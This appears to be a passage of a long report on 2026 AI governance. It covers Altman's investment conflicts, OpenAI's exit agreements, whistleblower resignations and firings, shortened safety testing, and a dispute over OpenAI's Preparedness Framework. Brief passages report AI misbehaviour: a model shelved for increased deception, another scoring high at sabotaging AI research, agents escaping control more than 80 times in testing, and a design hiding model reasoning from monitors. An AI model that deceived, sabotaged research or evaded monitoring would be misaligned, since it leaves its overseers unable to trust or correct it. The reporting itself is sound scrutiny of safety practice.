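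Both sides exaggerated the result. The jury had ruled only on timing, but OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk correctly said the court had never ruled on the merits, but he also said there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which no court has found. He said he would appeal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

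### Altman's investments

Some of the directors who dismissed Altman had also felt that he disclosed too little about his investments for them to work out how he might gain from deals he made for OpenAI, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review does not mention his investments.

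Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, many of them from his years at Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises new firms. He has used some of the shares as security for a credit line from JPMorgan and invested the borrowed money in more companies. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024. Lack of equity leaves a chief executive with less to gain from putting profit before the mission, but it also means that Altman may gain more from a deal that is good for one of his own companies than from one that is good for OpenAI.

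The best-documented case is Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman invested $375 million in it in 2021 and chaired its board. According to the Journal, he later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a funding round that would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Helion was then behind on its technical promises and short of cash. Altman also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was completing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, which may have made the request hard to refuse.

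OpenAI has a plausible reason to deal with Helion, since it needs enormous amounts of electricity. The conflict is over the share price, because OpenAI would want a low valuation as a buyer, while Altman would gain from a high one as an existing shareholder. OpenAI turned the investment down but acquired rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). Helion then used that arrangement to attract other investors, so OpenAI could add to the value of Altman's stake without investing.

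In June 2026 the Journal counted at least ten companies backed by Altman that had deals with OpenAI or were discussing them. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a lurid Chinese article that calls OpenAI Altman's private cash machine, repeated the count. The details below, apart from those on Helion and Stoke Space, come from that article and warrant more caution than the count.

| Company | Altman's interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
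|---|---|---|
| Helion, nuclear fusion | $375 million invested in 2021; former chairman | Rights to buy electricity; OpenAI rejected an investment |
| Stoke Space, rockets | Stake through his family office | Altman suggested a partnership on data centres in space |
| Cerebras, AI chips | Early investor | Agreement to buy chips, before Cerebras sold shares to the public |
| Retro Biosciences, research on ageing | Major investor; stake worth $258 million in December 2025 | Research partnership |

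According to the same article, a funding round in June 2026 valued Helion at $15.5 billion and Altman's stake at at least $4.1 billion. If those figures are right, the stake would have been worth about $9 billion at the price he had proposed that OpenAI pay, before allowing for the new shares. The lead investor, Thrive Capital, also invests in OpenAI, so even this lower price did not come from a complete outsider.

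None of this shows that OpenAI overpaid for anything. To show that, an investigator would need the terms of each deal, the alternatives OpenAI had and a record of who made the decision.

### Recusals and the board's safeguards

*The OpenAI Files* criticized the lack of announced recusals in 2025, meaning public statements that a leader would stay out of decisions in which he had a stake. That criticism is now out of date for Helion. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 and wrote on X that he would "still be recused from negotiations" because he kept his shares, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. A Helion spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that he had recused himself from a potential deal. Altman's statement did not cover his other investments.

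Recusal also has limits when the person recused is the chief executive. Altman took no part in the formal decision on investing in Helion, but the proposal was his, and the employees who reviewed it knew that. Some avoided an internal chat channel about the investment because they worried their messages could end up in court. OpenAI rejected the proposal, which is some evidence that its staff or directors could refuse him.

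In the company's main defence, Taylor testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" with the board about his other companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. If so, the directors now have the information their predecessors said they lacked. Outsiders cannot verify this, because OpenAI has not published the details of its stricter conflict rules or of the audit committee that reviews possible conflicts.

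There is less evidence about other leaders' outside interests. The trial showed that Brockman owned stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund, so he had a financial reason to welcome deals that benefited Altman's companies. OpenAI stressed in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity in it. Checking only for equity in OpenAI would miss most of the conflicts alleged against Altman, because a director can profit through a supplier or customer instead. D'Angelo was running Quora while he sat on OpenAI's board, and Fidji Simo was running the grocery delivery company Instacart when she joined the board in 2024. Outside jobs are normal for directors and show only where a conflict might arise. Finding out whether one did would require board minutes and recusal records, which private companies rarely publish.

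### Congress and the attorneys general

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. He said the committee was investigating whether executives used money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they held shares. He asked Altman to provide, by 22 May, a briefing on the audit committee, all documents about it since 2015, and OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies.

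The letter contains no new evidence. Comer took the allegations from the Journal's April investigation and a Reuters report on the trial, and cited both in his footnotes. He requested documents that reporters didn't have, but did not subpoena them. The Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the letter and that the audit committee's "findings were never disclosed". Business Today described only undisclosed safeguards, so it is unclear whether the committee ever produced findings about Altman.

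The Republican attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Iowa, West Virginia and Louisiana sent a separate letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", argued that state pension funds would bear the cost if it continued after OpenAI sold shares to the public, and asked the SEC to examine the company's prospectus closely. They too relied on the Journal's reporting, so the two letters do not independently confirm it. Politics may also have played a part. Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and critics accused Musk and other rivals of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI, though the Journal noted that Altman was also an ally of President Trump.

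A prospectus would have answered some of the questions, because companies must describe their significant dealings with executives in it. OpenAI had filed one confidentially by June 2026, according to *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026). Wallstreetcn reported that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter had gone to "related parties". That term includes big investors that are also suppliers, above all Microsoft, so the figure does not measure payments to Altman's companies.

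At the end of September Altman postponed the share sale until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). He argued that going public during a major change in what its models could do might push the company to put investors ahead of safety. The delay also meant that OpenAI would not have to publish its dealings with him until later, though there is no evidence that he wanted to avoid disclosure.

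### Leaders of other companies

Musk, who leads xAI, is the only other AI executive with a comparable public record, and part of it comes from his own lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he had registered a company through his family office as a for-profit version of OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who works for Musk's companies and has four children with him, testified about keeping him in touch with OpenAI after he left. Her testimony also showed that their relationship had begun much earlier than people knew. This is stronger evidence of a personal conflict involving an OpenAI director than anything known about D'Angelo or Simo.

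The SEC also sued Musk in 2018 for writing on Twitter that he had secured the money to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million without admitting wrongdoing, and he gave up the chairmanship for three years. A jury later found him and Tesla not liable in a shareholders' suit over the same post. In 2025 the SEC sued him again, for disclosing his stake in Twitter late. These cases are relevant to his candour with investors but provide little evidence about how he runs xAI.

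There is much less evidence about Meta's leaders. The trial record includes texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed a joint bid for OpenAI. Zuckerberg also testified in April 2025 in the government's antitrust case against Meta, but that case was about its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. There is even less evidence about how candid Google's leaders have been on AI. Both companies are publicly traded and must report significant dealings with their executives. This makes investments of the kind alleged against Altman harder to keep hidden, but the reports don't show whether executives mislead their boards.

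Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears in this material mostly as a critic of Altman. Anthropic has filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing, as Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) noted, so investors can check its leaders' declared dealings with the company. They can't yet do this for OpenAI. There is nothing comparable to the testimony about Altman on whether Amodei is candid with his own directors and staff. That may be because he has behaved better, but Anthropic has also never fired and reinstated its chief executive, or faced a billionaire co-founder with a motive to put its former executives under oath.

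## What employees and former employees have said about rushed safety testing

People who test AI models inside a company know things that system cards generally leave out, such as how many days they had for testing and whether managers had already set the launch date. For years, former OpenAI employees who talked about this risked losing a lot of money.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. *The OpenAI Files* quotes terms under which former employees broke the agreement if they admitted that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke their promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019.

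Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign and gave Piper the details. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company.

Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the threat should not have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

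Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer critical of the company, said that in July 2025 OpenAI could still forbid them to sell their shares. That power could make people careful about what they said, even if OpenAI never used it. The old agreements also make the record before May 2024 hard to interpret, because former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

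### The request for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to tolerate open criticism from staff. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. If these channels failed, they said, companies should not punish employees who went public.

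In response, OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. Both were internal, but the signatories had asked for a way to raise concerns outside the company as well.

### The promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting.

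Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the share of compute it was promised. OpenAI said it was integrating the team more deeply across its research, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do".

The promise covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, which would become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips. It set no amount for any one year, so OpenAI could have fallen behind in the first year and still kept its word by the fourth if it had not dissolved the team. Leike's account deserves more weight here than his broader complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products", because he ran the team and knew what it had asked for and received.

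He was one of many to leave. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two the company had reportedly fired. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Not all of them gave safety as their reason, so the number of departures is weaker evidence than the reasons Leike and Kokotajlo gave.

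### Shorter tests

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests for GPT-4o, the model it had released that May, into one week. One anonymous source told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

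Both accounts could be accurate. A team can run every test on its list in a week and still have no time to follow up on a strange result. The party is a small detail, but it suggests managers expected the tests to confirm a date they had already chosen.

OpenAI staff and outside testers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that they now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

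OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation weakens the comparison with GPT-4, since a computer can run in hours the kind of fixed test that once took people weeks. But it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to write a test for, which testers find by spending time with a model. The six months for GPT-4 may also overstate how long testing took, because OpenAI spent that time improving the model's behaviour as well as testing it.

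Outsiders could largely settle whether safety testing was rushed if companies published when each round began and ended. System cards generally give results but not dates, so the evidence that testing has become shorter still comes mostly from anonymous sources.

### Robinson's resignation

Few people who have spoken under their own names were as close to the testing as David Robinson. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

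Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing along with the systems' abilities (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. His complaint goes beyond short schedules, because even a long test before release would not satisfy him if the company still relied on accidents to find what it had missed.

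Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. According to extracts that Mowshowitz published, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who, as far as he knew, had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. This is useful inside evidence because OpenAI could refute it by naming such a colleague, and an outsider would struggle to discover it from a system card. Robinson also thought that nobody yet had the science to ensure that more capable models would behave safely when unobserved.

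OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, days before Robinson's essay appeared, because the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. So OpenAI's tests could stop a launch, but one cancelled release doesn't rebut Robinson's argument, which is about the dangers that tests don't catch.

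Some of his former colleagues agreed with him. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", and said practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knew about, which speeds up the launch without teaching the company anything. Another employee, who posts as "roon", defended the approach. He argued that if models had become too dangerous to scale much further, OpenAI would have learned that through iterative deployment.

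### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's warning reached far more people than Robinson's but contained less about testing. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

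He complained that neither company's safety work could withstand the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone, as Stanciuc (2026) sets out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not say that the work was fake. He had found Anthropic's efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his interview with The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic did not immediately comment on his departure.

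Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Outsiders can't test his estimate, but he would be expected to know if Anthropic had such a plan.

Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard "the same people express fear privately", as quoted in Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He did not name them, so readers have only his word for this.

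### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

All three had worked on preserving "monitorability", the ability to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so staff can read it. Balesni had drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He said that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

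On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but the company began looking for a leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied passing confidential information to The Information, and the three denied sharing any outside the company.

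The two sides gave these reasons for the dismissals:

| Employee | Reason the employee reported hearing | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; he believes OpenAI dismissed him for raising concerns about monitorability |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He understood this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied |
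| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three dismissed researchers had published the day before. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out",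 in a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Employers often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but OpenAI was asking the public to accept a finding without seeing the evidence. The three said they never received a written explanation, so they had none to publish either. Korbak's belief about the real motive is understandable, but it is an inference. It is also possible that they broke a rule on unapproved channels and that OpenAI enforced it more strictly because it disliked the people they were talking to.

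The effect on other staff doesn't depend on the answer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). This account is second-hand, and Balesni is in dispute with the company, but an employee who had read only OpenAI's statement would still not know which conversations with an evaluator were safe. Korbak asked for clear rules. The three also wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees that they feared the company would use the dismissals to limit METR's access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedded evaluators.

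OpenAI had had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed the superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. In each case the company gave a reason unrelated to safety, and the public could not examine the evidence for it.

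### Motives and the Pirate Wires report

People who leave in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, and those who stay may not be free to talk. When the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with AI company employees about extinction risk, most were with former staff. Mowshowitz attributed this to cultural pressure and a lack of permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. Current employees such as Hubinger and Achiam had something to lose by publicly agreeing with a critic, which makes their support valuable.

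Another difficulty is that the most precise claims, such as that GPT-4o's safety testing took a single week, came from anonymous sources. Robinson and Coxon gave their names but wrote mainly about culture and competition. Named witnesses seldom made specific claims, though Leike's complaint about computing power came close.

Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views, and within two days the conservative site Townhall questioned his motives in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). It reported that three prominent AI safety advocates, including Kokotajlo, had reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. It also reported that in 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for AI regulation. Moskovitz also invests in Anthropic, so the scholarship is a poor explanation for an attack on that company.

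On 24 September Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the arrangement and a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. DEY. also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. On the day of the email, the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered, "Not at all."

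Coxon gave The Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread it, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account. The email is consistent with this narrower denial because it dates from the day after the post. It is harder to reconcile with what he told Baier, whose question was not limited to the period before the post. Pirate Wires also reported that the firm had booked interviews in advance for another campaigner, Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm probably knew the announcement was coming. Neither Coxon nor DEY. responded to Pirate Wires' requests for comment.

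Kokotajlo later said that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. That makes "not at all" look incomplete at best, although advice from someone who had been through the same thing is not a publicity campaign.

The report casts more doubt on Coxon's candour than on his argument. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* noted that the report did not challenge his claims about risk, and Hubinger had confirmed much of what Coxon said about opinion inside Anthropic. The report matters more for his claim about what executives say in private, because that claim rests on his word. Money doesn't seem to explain his resignation. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest, and he still held equity in OpenAI, which he was also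 attacking.

Hiring professional help need not discredit a witness, who may face a large company with its own press office. Robinson had also hired a public relations firm, but he disclosed this in his essay, so critics could not accuse him of hiding it. He maintained that the decision to speak was his alone.

### What the law protects

SB 53 protects whistleblowers in California who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at AI companies. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50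 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

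These rules would help only some of the people described here. A tester who thinks a week is too short has a protected complaint if the company promised more time in its published framework, or if the haste creates a catastrophic danger. A general sense that the work is rushed would probably not qualify. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he may not have been in the protected group, and the statute does not list journalists or the public among those an employee may tell. It does not list outside evaluators either, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not have counted as protected reports, although concerns he raised with his managers might have.

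Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a public agency or a supervisor. Federal rules bar companies from obstructing reports to the SEC, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had done so. Employees of listed companies are also protected when they report suspected securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about safety work. In the European Union, whistleblower protection extends to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

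Most of these laws apply only when someone suspects that a rule has been broken, a problem the signatories of the 2024 letter had described. In May 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would also cover serious dangers that no law forbids. In autumn 2026, the researcher Alex Turner was still asking Congress for whistleblower protections in a statement for a Senate hearing on rogue AI.

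## Comparing product releases with written safety commitments

Outsiders can sometimes find out that a company has broken its own rules without an insider's help, by comparing its safety framework with the system card for each new model. The Midas Project does this on Watchtower, an online dashboard that tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher sets out the group's main findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

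### How Watchtower works

Long before a release, the watchdog has to start saving dated copies of each company's policy, comparing each new version with the last and logging the changes, since a company can edit a web page without telling anybody. A release can only break a rule that is in force at the time, so when a model comes out, the watchdog looks up that day's policy and picks out the rules that apply to the model. It then searches the system card for evidence that the company followed them. If the evidence is missing, the watchdog can ask the company, and it may learn more from the answer than from the card.

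The Midas Project had already tried a simpler check with its Seoul tracker, mostly of whether companies had published a suitable policy by the deadline. In February 2025, the group reported that most of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledge, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of it. Checking a particular release is harder because the company and the watchdog may disagree about what a rule means, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

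### The clause OpenAI called ambiguous

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the model passed the company's thresholds on three tests of hacking ability: professional-level puzzles, a benchmark of flaws in real web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was High, though it did not think the results proved it.

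OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets several duties for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI must protect the model from theft and, before releasing it, put safeguards in place against misuse by customers. The dispute is over another of these duties, to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This duty concerns what the model might do inside OpenAI, where staff were already using it and engineers had used early versions to debug its own training.

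Reading the clause literally, the Midas Project concluded that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because the model was High in cybersecurity. The group could find no sign that OpenAI had them.

OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had "long-range autonomy". The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in later versions.

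Both readings come from the same table, whose columns give the level of hacking ability that counts as High, the resulting risks, and the safeguards. Autonomy appears only in the risks column, where OpenAI warns that a model that could get around its monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. OpenAI reads the misalignment safeguards as a response to this risk, so it considers them unnecessary when the risk is absent. The heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives this reading some support.

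The wording of the duty favours the Midas Project because the only condition is large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added a second. A separate table covers long-range autonomy, where the suggested response for a model that is High in any category is a report on safeguards against misalignment. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that rule.

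*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, summarised the new rules before anyone had a stake in how they were interpreted. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, followed by the word "probably". At least one careful reader therefore understood the clause as the Midas Project later did, though not with complete confidence. OpenAI had promoted the new version as offering "clearer operational guidance" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

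### OpenAI's defence and its critics

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said that the model had been through the company's full testing and governance process, that it had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this result.

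Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz also found the wording clear. The Midas Project added that if OpenAI thought the rule was unclear, it should have clarified the wording before releasing the model.

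Mowshowitz also argued, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, that OpenAI had broken its framework even as OpenAI itself interpreted it. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no threshold for judging the results. It relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing computer commands. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the current version of that test, up from 64% for the model before it. OpenAI had treated "we can't rule it out" as a reason for caution about hacking ability, and Mowshowitz said it should have done the same with autonomy.

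This objection is strong, but the framework doesn't fully settle it. OpenAI defined long-range autonomy but set no High or Critical level for it, so it had no written rule for cases of doubt. The definition is also demanding. One user quoted by Mowshowitz had left the model working on software for more than eight hours, which is impressive but far from planning and carrying out a cyberattack without direction. OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but it had no good test to show it.

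OpenAI also could not argue that it had met the higher standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the system reviewed activity only afterwards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards, though it took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model for OpenAI, found low rates of covert deception. It also found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than any it had tested before, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

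The critics have the better argument on the wording, but no court or regulator has ruled on it. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships.

If California found a violation, the fine would be small relative to OpenAI's value. Nolan reported that the total could run into millions of dollars. Gallagher values OpenAI at $730 billion, so the $1 million maximum for one violation would be about one part in 730,000. Mowshowitz wrote that in OpenAI's position he would not delay the model by even a day to avoid such a fine. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it.

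### What California did next

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The same month, Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of the interview.

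Bonta's public action since then has focused on later events. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served a subpoena that also covered other incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 30 September, Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta had said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

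The lawsuit he filed in November brings one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Press accounts of the complaint mention neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex, so the Midas Project's allegation seems not to have advanced since February.

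Part of Bonta's case nevertheless resembles Watchtower's method. He argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive because its conduct did not match them. He also has evidence that a watchdog could not have demanded, including OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

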